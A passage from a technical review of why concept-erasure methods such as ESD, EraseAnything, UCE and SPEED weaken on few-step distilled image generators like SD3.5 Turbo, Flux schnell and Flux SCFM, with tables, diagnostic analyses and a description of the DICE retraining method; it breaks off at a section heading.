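
Fast students produce more nudity than their teachers even when nobody has tried to erase anything.

| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | SD-Checker@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Flux dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| Flux SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

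SD3.5 Turbo's NudeNet rate is 33% higher than its teacher's, and Flux SCFM's is 28% higher. With 5,000 images per model, these gaps of seven or eight percentage points are too large to be sampling error. SD3.5 Turbo's images are also more explicit by SD-Checker's underlying similarity score. Of the SD3.5 images that scored above 0.25, 77% came from Turbo.

Explicit training images probably didn't make Flux SCFM less safe than its teacher, because Ziv and Sharif distilled it on LAION-Pop after removing every image with an NSFW score of 0.2 or more. The guidance setting may explain part of the gap, since Flux SCFM ran at 5 and Flux dev at 3.5. Running both models at the same setting would show how much of the gap remains.

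The gap doesn't extend to every kind of unsafe content. On violent prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt, the Q16 classifier flagged fewer images from SD3.5 Large Turbo than from its teacher, SD3.5 Large (56.4% against 62.3%), but more from the Flux student than from its teacher (59.7% against 54.6%). Choi and Yoon also got mixed results with a four-step MeanFlow student and its teacher, FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of Flux dev. The student produced more nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts (70.9% against 64.6%) but much less on MMA-Diffusion prompts (41.7% against 66.5%). There is therefore good evidence that distillation makes a model less safe on plainly explicit prompts for two pairs of models, but only weak evidence beyond that.

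### Fewer steps on the same model

Distillation changes both the weights and the number of steps. To isolate the effect of the steps, Ziv and Sharif generated 200 images at each step count from a single suggestive prompt, reusing the same starting noise. They measured the images' CLIP similarity to the word "nudity". For Flux dev, the similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight. For SD3.5 Turbo, it rose from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one.

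One prompt is weak evidence, so they also ran the ordinary models, including two erased ones, on all 1,000 prompts at 16 steps, which is still enough to produce a coherent image.

| Model | Default steps | NudeNet at default | NudeNet at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 24.9% |
| Flux dev | 50 | 25.6% | 28.1% |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Flux dev with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 10.0% |

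Erasure was weaker with fewer steps in 14 of the 16 comparisons, which covered both detectors with one image and with five. The two exceptions were both SD-Checker@5 rates. The NudeNet rate rose by a relative 10% or so on average, but most of that came from Flux dev, which also had the larger cut in steps. The changes on SD3.5 Large are small enough to be chance.

Cutting steps barely weakened erasure. EraseAnything removed 68% of Flux dev's flagged images at 50 steps and 64% at 16. ESD's removal rate on SD3.5 Large went from 66% to 65%. A moderate cut in steps therefore can't explain the much larger losses in distilled students, although results from an ordinary model at 16 steps are weak evidence about a model at four.

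### What the four methods remove

Every method leaves more nudity in a student than in its teacher. But the students also generate more nudity before erasure, so the table also gives, in brackets, the share of flagged images that each method removed.

| Model | Before | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 24.3% | 8.2% (66%) | 14.8% (39%) | 18.5% (24%) | 22.4% (8%) |
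| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% (53%) | 29.9% (7%) | 22.5% (30%) | 28.9% (10%) |
| Flux dev | 25.6% | 5.7% (78%) | 8.2% (68%) | 21.1% (18%) | 22.8% (11%) |
| Flux SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% (74%) | 16.3% (50%) | 27.8% (15%) | 30.8% (6%) |
| Flux schnell | 23.5% | 17.9% (24%) | 16.1% (32%) | 18.2% (22%) | 21.0% (10%) |

ESD is only slightly weaker on Flux SCFM, the lightly distilled student, where it removes 74% of the flagged images, compared with 78% on the teacher. On SD3.5 Turbo, which Stability AI distilled adversarially, ESD removes 53%, compared with 66% on the teacher. EraseAnything weakens more than ESD on both students, losing about a quarter of its effect on Flux SCFM and nearly all of it on SD3.5 Turbo, even though it was designed for flow-matching models.

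The rates left after erasure support Ziv and Sharif's description of the weakness as consistent across methods, but the shares removed do not. UCE removed a larger share from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher, and SPEED removed a slightly larger share. Both removed a slightly smaller share from Flux SCFM than from its teacher. Neither method removes much from any model, but in these tests only the two methods that train the weights lose much of their effect on a student.

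Light distillation appears to weaken erasure more when SD-Checker counts the unsafe images. ESD removed 47% of them on Flux dev and 35% on Flux SCFM, and 28% on the SD3.5 teacher and 14% on SD3.5 Turbo. EraseAnything lowered the rate of images flagged as unsafe on Turbo only from 66.5% to 66.3%.

All of these results get worse when each prompt is tried several times. After ESD, 21% of prompts still produced at least one NudeNet-flagged image in five tries on Flux dev, compared with 26% on Flux SCFM, 37% on SD3.5 Turbo and 44% on schnell.

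Image quality fell even where erasure was weak. EraseAnything lowered SD3.5 Turbo's HPSv2 score by 0.012, a large drop for an erasure method, while removing only 7% of the flagged images. ESD lowered schnell's score by 0.011 but barely changed the scores of Flux dev and Flux SCFM. Gentle settings therefore don't explain the failures on Turbo and schnell.

### Why schnell is a poor comparison

Schnell has the weakest ESD result in the table, but Black Forest Labs has not disclosed schnell's teacher, so outsiders can't tell how much of that weakness came from distillation. The teacher may not be Flux dev, so comparing the two models mixes the effect of fast sampling with any other difference between them. Ziv and Sharif therefore left schnell out of their teacher-student comparisons.

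Before erasure, schnell's NudeNet rate of 23.5% is slightly below Flux dev's, so schnell also breaks the pattern of fast models starting out less safe. The schnell result still matters to anyone erasing concepts from that model, but SD3.5 Turbo is the only adversarially distilled student here with a known teacher. The contrast between light and adversarial distillation therefore rests on one clean teacher-student pair of each kind, from different model families.

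### Milder, adversarial and violent prompts

Ziv and Sharif also tested the three fast models on I2P, where only 4% to 6% of images are flagged before erasure. ESD reduced flagged images by 72% on Flux SCFM, 59% on SD3.5 Turbo and 38% on schnell, the same ranking as before. EraseAnything raised Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 4.7%.

Prompts built to defeat erasure give a different order. The table shows how often they produced nudity.

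| Attack and model | Before | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, SD3.5 Turbo | 72.6% | 19.5% | 72.9% | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell, Flux SCFM | 83.8% | 41.5% | 52.6% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell, Flux schnell | 84.7% | 70.4% | 80.1% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, SD3.5 Turbo | 94.1% | 70.6% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Flux SCFM | 90.9% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 79.5% | 88.6% |
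| UnlearnDiffAtk, Flux schnell | 87.9% | 75.8% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 84.8% |

On Ring-A-Bell, ESD works better on SD3.5 Turbo than on the lightly distilled Flux SCFM. UnlearnDiffAtk gets past ESD more than half the time on all three models. Its success rates are consistent with test sets of only 33 to 44 prompts, so small differences between methods mean little.

The methods rank in the opposite order on violence. ESD removed only 9% to 11% of the images that Q16 flagged on the three fast models, while EraseAnything removed 40% on schnell, 23% on SD3.5 Turbo and 15% on Flux SCFM. So even when one method works poorly against nudity in a fast model, another may work better against violence. Neither the attacks nor the violence tests include erased teachers, so we can't tell from them how much of the weakness is due to distillation.

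### A MeanFlow student

Choi and Yoon independently compared a teacher, FLUX.1-lite at eight steps, with its MeanFlow student at four. They ran the existing methods as baselines for their own sampling-time method. They counted an image as unsafe if the detector's probability exceeded 0.6.

| Prompts | Number | FLUX.1-lite, before and after ESD | MeanFlow, before and after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 79 | 64.6% → 59.5% | 70.9% → 67.1% |
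| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 400 | 66.5% → 37.0% | 41.7% → 28.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 250 | 82.4% → 35.2% | 80.8% → 48.4% |

The drop from 70.9% to 67.1% is a difference of only three prompts out of 79, so it is weak evidence that ESD failed almost completely. The larger sets are more informative. On MMA-Diffusion, ESD removed 44% of the unsafe images for the teacher and 31% for the student. For violence, it removed 57% and 40%. In both cases ESD was about 30% less effective on the student than on the teacher, compared with about 19% less on SD3.5 Turbo.

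Choi and Yoon trained ESD on FLUX.1-lite and added the resulting change in weights to the MeanFlow student. Their numbers therefore measure how well an existing edit transfers, and training ESD directly on the student might erase the concept more or less effectively. The transferred edit also damaged ordinary images, raising FID from 60.0 to 69.0, while the same edit on FLUX.1-lite lowered FID slightly.

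Their EraseAnything adapter for the student also came from FLUX.1-lite, but they used a gentler version on FLUX.1-lite itself to protect its image quality, so the two results aren't comparable. UCE is the only weight-editing method they computed on the student's own weights. At the same strength setting, it removed 12% of violence on the teacher and 18% on the student. Ziv and Sharif also found that UCE keeps most of its modest effect on a fast model.

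### Objects, characters and styles on schnell

Erasure might work better on narrower concepts than nudity. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang and colleagues applied ESD to schnell as a baseline for their own method and used LLaVA, a multimodal language model, to check whether the concept still appeared in the images.

| Concepts erased | Schnell before | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
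| Objects (gun, knife, drug) | 100% | 78% |
| Characters, e.g. Hulk and Batman | 100% | 81% |
| Art styles, e.g. Picasso and Monet | 37% | 4% |

The result for styles is less impressive than it looks, because LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 37% of images before erasure. Even so, ESD cut that rate by about nine-tenths, compared with about a fifth for objects and characters.

The result for characters differs sharply from Grebe and colleagues' test on Flux dev, where ESD reduced recognition of Stitch from 100% to 0%. Different characters, judges and settings could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. In the same experiment on Schnell, Concept Ablation, the older anchor-based method, left only 11% of characters recognisable, but it badly damaged everything else, raising FID from 40.4 to 96.5.

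Zhang and colleagues got a better nudity result with ESD than Ziv and Sharif did. On Zhang and colleagues' ordinary prompts, ESD cut schnell's rate from 64% to 22%, a reduction of two-thirds. Ziv and Sharif got a 24% reduction on the same model, and the ESD baseline in *FlowErase-RL* removed 30% of detections. The prompts explain some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' examples include museum statues and clothed couples. But their ESD also did better on Ring-A-Bell, where 45% to 59% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 70% for Ziv and Sharif. ESD's effectiveness on schnell evidently depends heavily on the choice of settings.

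### SDXL Turbo and latent consistency models

Direct tests on older fast models are rare. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran ESD and UCE on SDXL Turbo, the adversarially distilled student that predicts noise. They trained one version of ESD with one-step sampling and another with four-step sampling, and tested each at the step count used to train it. They also ran ESD on SDXL at 30 steps and on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 50. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier still detected the concept.

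| Concept | Turbo, 1 step, before and after ESD | Turbo, 4 steps, before and after ESD | SDXL after ESD | SD 1.4 after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 92.6% → 92.6% | 88.4% → 74.9% | 38.4% | 22.8% |
| Van Gogh | 42.3% → 41.0% | 92.3% → 98.9% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Church | 98.4% → 99.2% | 99.2% → 96.4% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Parachute | 98.4% → 98.4% | 98.0% → 17.2% | 90.0% | 42.0% |

ESD erases nudity and Van Gogh's style from SDXL but mostly fails to erase them from its few-step student. It fails to erase churches from either model, so that weakness comes from the move to a larger model rather than from fast sampling.

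At one step, ESD hardly changed the model. The FID between the erased and original models' images was about 1 or less for every concept, possibly because one-step sampling supplies only latents of almost pure noise, where the noise form of the loss gives very little training signal. At four steps, ESD changed the model much more (FID was 60 after erasing nudity) but didn't remove much nudity.

UCE also did worse on Turbo in this experiment, leaving nudity in 69% of Turbo's four-step images and 48% of SDXL's. This seems to contradict the results on flow-matching models, but the two edits weren't equally strong. The edit to SDXL was far more destructive, with an FID of 139 against 37 on Turbo.

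Xiahou and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the official implementations, which were written mainly for older models. Ziv and Sharif's tuned ESD did much better on SD3.5 Turbo, another adversarial student, so better settings might improve the SDXL Turbo results too. There don't appear to be any published tests of these methods on latent consistency models.

### What the detectors count

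Nearly all of these numbers come from automatic detectors, and researchers use different settings for the same detector. Ziv and Sharif use a NudeNet threshold of 0.2, while *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 but also counts feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, so a picture of someone barefoot can count as nudity.

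Dividing by the unerased model's rate removes only some of this difference. Suppose erasure turns clear nudity into blurred nudity, and NudeNet's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A paper that uses a threshold of 0.6 would count the edit as a success, while one that uses 0.2 would still count the image as nude.

Some researchers have started using multimodal language models instead. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses one as its main judge of nudity, citing NudeNet's limitations on synthetic images. But when Choi and Yoon used GPT-4o to score images, it refused to score some of the unsafe ones, and they had to count every refusal as unsafe.

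Detectors are least reliable when erasure damages the image. When ESD was used to erase parachutes from SDXL Turbo, the classifier found one in only 17% of images, by far the best ESD result on that model. But a CLIP test still matched 68% of the same images to the word "parachute". Xiahou and colleagues inspected the images and found dense, abstract, cartoonish scenes. If ESD distorts bodies similarly when it erases nudity from a fast model, NudeNet will miss some of the remaining nudity, and the loss of erasure in fast models could be larger than measured.

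## Why few-step models resist erasure

ESD and EraseAnything lose much of their effect on some distilled students, and cutting an ordinary model to 16 steps doesn't reproduce that loss, so the cause is probably how distillation changes the weights. Ziv and Sharif tested three possible explanations: speed and erasure might need opposite changes to the same weights, distillation might leave a model too fragile to edit, or it might distort the concept direction $\delta$ that ESD uses to compute its target. Research on why fast models draw such similar images suggests that another cause is that these models settle an image's layout in their first step.

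### Whether speed and erasure conflict

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the distillation loss and $g_e$ the gradient of the ESD loss, both for the same weights. A small erasing step of size $\alpha$ changes the distillation loss by about $-\alpha\, g_s\cdot g_e$. If the gradients point in opposite directions, every erasing step makes the model worse at fast generation. The cosine between them measures this:

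$$\cos(g_s, g_e) = \frac{g_s\cdot g_e}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_e\|}$$

A value of −1 means direct opposition, and 0 means that a small step for one objective doesn't affect the other.

Ziv and Sharif ran the start of SCFM distillation on Flux dev and SD3.5 Large. Every eight updates, they computed the distillation and ESD gradients for the LoRA weights at the same noise level, using "nudity" as the concept and 50 images from the original model. They updated the weights with only the distillation gradient. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between the two gradients and its standard deviation.

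| Noise level | Flux dev | SD3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66–1.00 | −0.002 ± 0.042 | +0.011 ± 0.081 |
| 0.33–0.66 | −0.016 ± 0.095 | −0.015 ± 0.074 |
| 0.00–0.33 | −0.004 ± 0.044 | +0.003 ± 0.052 |

The largest mean cosine between the two objectives' gradients is only 0.0158 in magnitude. The standard deviations are several times larger, so individual updates sometimes helped or hindered each other slightly, but these effects cancelled out. This is good evidence that the objectives don't strongly oppose each other, but weaker evidence that they are compatible, because unrelated gradients over millions of weights also usually have a cosine near zero.

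The test also covers only the first 12.5% of distillation, when the model still resembled its teacher. Developers usually erase concepts from a finished student. By then the distillation loss is near a minimum and its gradient is small, so the test would detect little. The damage from an edit would depend on how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from that minimum. Ziv and Sharif also did not run adversarial distillation, which produced the students that resist ESD most, because it required too many resources.

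### Fragility

A model is fragile in this sense if a small change to its input or weights causes a large change in its prediction. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so Ziv and Sharif estimated a local version by trying a few random perturbations $\xi_i$ of the latent and keeping the largest ratio:

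$$\hat L_z = \max_i \frac{\|v_\theta(z+\xi_i,\varnothing,\sigma) - v_\theta(z,\varnothing,\sigma)\|}{\|\xi_i\|}$$

They did the same for the weights, adding random noise to each weight matrix in proportion to its size. The latents came from 500 LAION-Pop photographs with added noise. Random perturbations almost certainly miss the most sensitive direction, so the estimates are lower bounds, but they can still be compared between models.

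| Few-step model | Compared with | Median ratio, latents | Median ratio, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux schnell | Flux dev | 4.78 | 4.37 |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 1.81 | 2.32 |
| Flux SCFM | Flux dev | 1.01 | 1.07 |

The same small change to the latent therefore moves schnell's prediction almost five times as far as Flux dev's. Schnell's latent ratio stayed between 3.7 and 4.9 when the number of perturbations was changed from 4 to 16, or their size from 0.01% to 1% of the latent's length.

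The fast models are most sensitive at noise levels close to 1, where ordinary models are least sensitive. A possible explanation, which Ziv and Sharif don't discuss, comes from rearranging the formula for the estimated clean image to get $v = (z - \hat x_0)/\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$, an ordinary model's $\hat x_0$ is a blurred average that hardly depends on the noise, so a change in $z$ changes $v$ by about the same amount. If a student turns each noise sample into its own sharp image, its $\hat x_0$ must vary with $z$, which can make $v$ much more sensitive.

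If this is right, the models that produce the best images in one step should be the most sensitive, and they are. Going from four steps to one lowers the HPSv2 quality score by 0.002 on schnell, 0.032 on SD3.5 Turbo and 0.058 on Flux SCFM. Some of the fragility may therefore be unavoidable when generating an image in one step.

Fragility probably weakens erasure through side effects. When a model's predictions move easily, an update aimed at nudity also moves predictions for other prompts, so a developer who wants to keep image quality has to stop sooner. Without these side effects, a fragile model should, if anything, be easier to edit. On schnell, ESD damaged ordinary images while removing only 24% of the flagged ones, which fits this explanation, but Ziv and Sharif didn't test the link directly.

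The sensitivity measurements also used only the null prompt. Distillation trains the student to respond to real prompts, so its predictions may be less stable for the null prompt than for the prompts used to generate images. Repeating the measurements with real prompts would show whether the ratios overstate the problem.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite. In *Restoring Initial Noise Sensitivity in Text-to-Image Distillation via Geometric Alignment*, they argue that distilled students respond too weakly to changes in the noise. But in their measurements on a student of PixArt-α, another open generator, the student's response to a small change was 98% as large as the teacher's. The difference was in its direction, which was almost unrelated to the teacher's (cosine 0.012).

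The two findings are compatible. Students produce similar images because replacing the whole noise sample changes the layout too little, but such a model can still respond strongly to a tiny change. Both groups also found that the student responds differently from its teacher, which could be a problem for methods designed around the teacher's behaviour.

### A rotated concept direction

If distillation changes $\delta$, ESD pushes the student in a different direction. To check this, Ziv and Sharif compared $\delta$ for "nudity" in students and full-step models on the same 1,000 latents, made from LAION-Pop photographs.

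The last column of the table, calculated from the cosine, shows how far a step along the student's $\delta$ moves perpendicular to the full-step model's $\delta$ for each unit it moves parallel to it.

| Few-step model | Cosine with full-step $\delta$ | Angle | Length relative to full-step $\delta$ | Sideways movement per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux schnell | 0.07 | 86° | 2–5 times | 14 |
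| SD3.5 Turbo | 0.30 | 73° | 1.2–3.9 times | 3.2 |
| Flux SCFM | 0.64 | 50° | about 1.4 times | 1.2 |

For example, suppose the teacher's concept direction is $(0, 2)$. A student direction of the same length with a cosine of 0.30 to the teacher's is about $(1.9, 0.6)$. ESD with $\eta = 1$ moves the student's prediction by $-2\delta$, or $(-3.8, -1.2)$, whereas it would move the teacher's by $(0, -4)$. Most of the student's update goes into the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept as the teacher represents it.

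Ziv and Sharif call built-in guidance a main driver of this distortion, but their evidence supports this for the length of $\delta$, not its direction. Ideal guidance lengthens the concept direction but cannot rotate it, and in their guidance sweep on Flux dev, the cosine with schnell's $\delta$ rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. Judging by the guidance-1 experiment, the extra length probably isn't what hurts erasure.

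Drift in the null-prompt prediction fits the rotation better. SCFM, like LADD, trains only the prompted prediction directly and changes the null-prompt one through the shared weights. Because $\delta$ is much shorter than either prediction, a small drift that the two don't share can rotate $\delta$ by a large angle.

Null-prompt predictions also deteriorate in other kinds of training. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models fine-tuned for new tasks, such as drawing an object from another angle. Although that training usually includes the null condition 5% to 20% of the time, the models became much worse at generating images without a prompt.

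Guided images improved when the null prediction came from the original model instead. For a model that produces variations of a picture, FID fell from 8.4 to 6.7. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues didn't test step distillation, but a student that never trains on the null prompt seems at least as likely to have this problem.

Rotation could also arise with a perfectly trained null prompt, because a fast model's first predictions are sharp. The ESD target can be written in terms of estimated clean images, since its coefficients sum to one. With $\eta = 1$ it is

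$$\hat x_{\text{target}} = 2\,\hat x_0(\varnothing) - \hat x_0(c)$$

At high noise, an ordinary model's estimates for the null prompt and the concept prompt are similar blurs, and their difference is roughly what nudity adds on average. A few-step student might instead predict a sharp landscape for the null prompt and a sharp nude for the concept prompt. The difference then includes everything that distinguishes the two pictures, including the trees and the sky. The erasure target is twice the landscape minus the nude, which isn't a plausible image.

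*Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay et al., 2025) describes the same problem in ordinary guidance. In few-step models, the predictions for a wanted and an unwanted prompt become very different images after a single step, and extrapolating between them causes severe artefacts. The paper illustrates this with examples but doesn't measure how far the predictions diverge. Its method instead extrapolates between attention features inside the network, and works on both schnell and SD3.5 Turbo. These models evidently still represent the contrast between two prompts in a usable form, even where subtracting their outputs fails.

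A developer with access to the teacher could test how much the rotation matters by giving ESD the teacher's $\delta$ while training the student. If erasure improved, the rotated direction would be at least part of the reason the student resists erasure. Ziv and Sharif don't report such a test.

### Why short schedules make the distortion worse

A student's $\delta$ differs most from the full-step model's at high noise. Because ESD uses on-policy latents, the sampling schedule determines how often it trains at high noise. A one-step model makes its only prediction at $\sigma = 1$, so every on-policy latent is pure noise. Four equally spaced steps give latents at $\sigma = 1$, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

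Many flow-matching models also shift their schedules towards high noise. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) lists the noise levels for a four-step student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3 Medium) as 1, 0.898, 0.75 and 0.5. If ESD chose among these at random, half of its latents would have a noise level of about 0.9 or more, and none would be below 0.5.

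The 28-step teacher has the same concentration, since it uses the same shift and makes seven of its predictions, a quarter of the total, between 1 and 0.91. Unlike the students', though, the teacher's concept direction is still usable at those levels. The teacher also makes some predictions below 0.5, where ESD can train on latents that a four-step student never reaches.

If high-noise latents were the main obstacle to erasure, spreading the training latents evenly across noise levels should remove more nudity. DICE, the retraining method Ziv and Sharif built on their diagnosis, normally makes its latents by adding noise to a finished image at a random level. The table shows their results when they used on-policy latents instead and kept the rest of the method the same.

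| Model | NudeNet, even noise levels | NudeNet, on-policy | Change in HPSv2 with on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 3.2% | 2.7% | −0.018 |
| Flux SCFM | 5.3% | 1.3% | −0.012 |
| Flux schnell | 4.6% | 8.0% | −0.009 |

Training on on-policy latents removed more nudity from two of the three models, but image quality fell sharply on all three. So training at high noise doesn't necessarily prevent erasure, but it seems to damage ordinary images more, which would force a developer using ESD to choose gentler settings.

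The measurements of $\delta$ come from noised photographs, not from runs prompted with "nudity". They show how the models compare on identical inputs, but the distortion could be larger or smaller on the latents that ESD trains on.

### Early fixing of the image

The first step also determines more of the image in a few-step model. Gandikota and Bau used DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people, to compare the estimated clean image after each step with the finished image. Distilled versions of SDXL had most of the final composition in place after one step. The original SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to reach the same point, or about 15 steps in a 50-step run.

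They then replaced the student's first step with one from the original SDXL. The average DreamSim distance between images made from the same prompt rose from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's 0.337. Changing that one step restored the variety, which is stronger evidence than the comparison of intermediate images alone.

Tang and colleagues found the same in a flow-matching model. They replaced the first step of the SD3 Medium student with the teacher's seven small steps over the same interval and left the other three unchanged. The diversity score rose from 0.214 to 0.312, compared with 0.269 for the full teacher. Replacing further steps added little, and the first accounted for 91% of the total gain.

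A few-step model may have fewer chances to avoid an erased concept. An erased 50-step model can steer away from a nude figure over many predictions while the composition is still forming. If a four-step student places the figure in its first prediction, the remaining steps mostly refine what is already there. The erasure then has to work at that first step's noise level, where the student's concept direction is least reliable.

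However, neither group measured when nudity appears, and an image's layout isn't the same as its content. Gandikota and Bau also tried skipping the student's first step, and the images matched their prompts as well as before (a CLIP score of 31.71 against 31.69). The later steps can evidently supply the prompted content without the usual first step. Removing a concept only from the first prediction might therefore fail, because the next one could restore it.

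A small edit can still change the first step a great deal. Tang and colleagues trained 233,472 extra parameters, about 0.002% of the network, that act only during the first step of a four-step student of Flux dev. The added parameters increased the diversity of the student's images by 48%. In a control on the SD3 Medium student, a random change of the same kind had almost no effect on diversity. This suggests that developers can edit the first step precisely if they have a good training target, which ESD may lack on these models.

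### How well the causes fit the erasure results

Among the three students that Ziv and Sharif tested, the most altered model was also the hardest for ESD to edit. Schnell has the highest sensitivity and the most rotated concept direction, and ESD removed the smallest share of its flagged images. SD3.5 Turbo comes next on each measure, followed by Flux SCFM. But three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the proposed causes all increase together, so the ranking can't separate their effects.

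EraseAnything doesn't follow the ranking. It removed 32% of flagged images from schnell but only 7% from Turbo, although schnell is more fragile and its concept direction is more rotated. EraseAnything contains the ESD loss, so its failure on Turbo needs further explanation, possibly in its attention penalty or settings.

A few-step model can resist erasure without being fragile. Flux SCFM is no more sensitive than its known teacher, and its guidance setting accounts for the extra length of its concept direction, yet EraseAnything removed only 50% of its flagged images, compared with 68% on Flux dev. Of the causes considered here, only the 50-degree rotation and the early fixing of the image could explain this gap. ESD's removal rate was only slightly lower on Flux SCFM than on Flux dev (74% against 78%), so a rotation of that size doesn't badly weaken every method that uses $\delta$.

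UCE gives some evidence that the concept direction matters. It doesn't use $\delta$, and it kept its modest effect on SD3.5 Turbo while ESD and EraseAnything lost some of theirs. But UCE edits only the layers that bring in the text, so it may also avoid fragile parts of the network. DICE shows that erasure is still possible with a rotated direction. It computes its ESD target from the student's own $\delta$, yet it left 3.2% of Turbo's images flagged, compared with 15.0% for ESD. DICE also adds other loss terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

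The most extreme measurements are the least certain, because they compare schnell with Flux dev, which may not be its teacher. The cosine of 0.07 and the nearly fivefold sensitivity may therefore partly reflect differences that distillation didn't cause. The changes in SD3.5 Turbo, whose teacher is known, are smaller but still large, with a 73-degree rotation and roughly doubled sensitivity.

Ziv and Sharif describe their experiments as diagnostic and leave the causal question open. Answering it would require several students of one teacher that differ in only one respect. For example, a developer could distil Flux dev twice with SCFM, train only one student with the null prompt, and then run ESD on both. SCFM takes little enough compute to make this practical, but it produces a student without the fragility seen in schnell and Turbo. Testing fragility as a cause would require repeating adversarial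 distillation, which so far only well-funded companies have done for models of this size.

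## Retraining a few-step generator to forget

A developer with only a released fast model can try to erase a concept from it without knowing exactly why such models resist erasure. Ziv and Sharif designed DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure) to address the two problems they had measured, fragility and a distorted concept direction. DICE trains a LoRA adapter on the student without the teacher or another round of distillation. Minimalist Concept Erasure, which Zhang and colleagues tested on schnell, instead trains on finished images. Closed-form edits such as UCE use a formula instead of training to change the layers that process the prompt.

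### The three parts of DICE's loss

DICE minimises a weighted sum of three losses: the ESD loss, an attention loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$ with weight $\lambda_1$, and a preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ with weight $\lambda_2$.

DICE uses the velocity form of the ESD term with the student's own predictions, so it still uses the distorted concept direction. However, it applies the loss to different latents and adds two other terms.

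The attention term is EraseAnything's penalty on attention to the concept word, here "nude". It doesn't use $\delta$, so a rotated concept direction doesn't affect it.

The last term keeps the edited model close to the frozen student, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \big\|v_\theta(z,c) - v_{\theta^*}(z,c)\big\|_2^2$$

As Ziv and Sharif print it, this term uses the same concept prompt $c$ as the ESD term, so the two terms pull the same prediction in opposite directions. Ignoring the attention term, the prediction that minimises their sum is

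$$v = v_{\theta^*}(z,c) - \frac{1+\eta}{1+\lambda_2}\,\delta$$

Suppose the student predicts $(1,0)$ for the null prompt and $(1,2)$ for the concept. With $\eta = 1$, ESD alone would train the concept prediction towards $(1,-2)$. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the best compromise is $(1,0)$, the same as the null-prompt prediction. So if the code follows the printed formula, raising $\lambda_2$ also has the effect of lowering $\eta$. Ziv and Sharif don't give the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the paper, so it's hard to tell how strong the erasure target is.

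### One training iteration

Each iteration of DICE has four steps:

1. The frozen student generates a clean latent $x_0$ from the concept prompt. For most models the prompt is "a nude woman". SD3.5 Turbo gets a more explicit one, because it produces more unsafe images that way.
2. The training code draws a noise level $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian noise sample $x_1$, and mixes them with the clean latent: $z = x_0 + \sigma(x_1 - x_0)$.
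3. The frozen student predicts the velocity at $z$ for the concept prompt and for the null prompt, which gives the ESD target. The edited model predicts the velocity for the concept prompt, and the code computes all three losses at this same $z$.
4. The AdamW optimiser updates the adapter.

Each training iteration needs about seven forward passes for a four-step student. The adapter has rank 256 and changes the query, key, value and output projections in the joint attention layers, for both text and image tokens. Ziv and Sharif set $\eta = 1$, use a learning rate of 0.0001 and stop after 100 updates, which takes about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

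DICE re-noises a finished image, so its training noise levels don't depend on the sampling schedule, and it can train even a one-step student at $\sigma = 0.3$ or 0.6. The re-noised latents should still resemble those the student was distilled on, because distillation methods also make training latents by adding noise to clean ones.

### Why the frozen student is the reference

The ordinary flow-matching target, $x_1 - x_0$, is the wrong one for preserving a distilled student, even if the student is a flow-matching model. ADD, LADD and SCFM all train the student to imitate its teacher's outputs or long jumps, so its velocities may differ systematically from those that ordinary flow matching would produce. Training on $x_1 - x_0$ would start pulling the student away from its few-step behaviour at the first update.

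An ordinary model doesn't match $x_1 - x_0$ exactly either, since many pairs of image and noise can produce the same latent. But once it is trained, its errors average out and leave only a small average gradient, while a student's differences are systematic and don't average out.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ starts at zero because the edited model and the frozen student are identical, and it takes effect only once the other two losses have moved the prediction. It also gives a steadier signal than $x_1 - x_0$, which depends on the particular pair, because the frozen student returns the same velocity every time for a given latent. This steadiness probably matters in a run of only 100 updates.

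### How much nudity DICE removes

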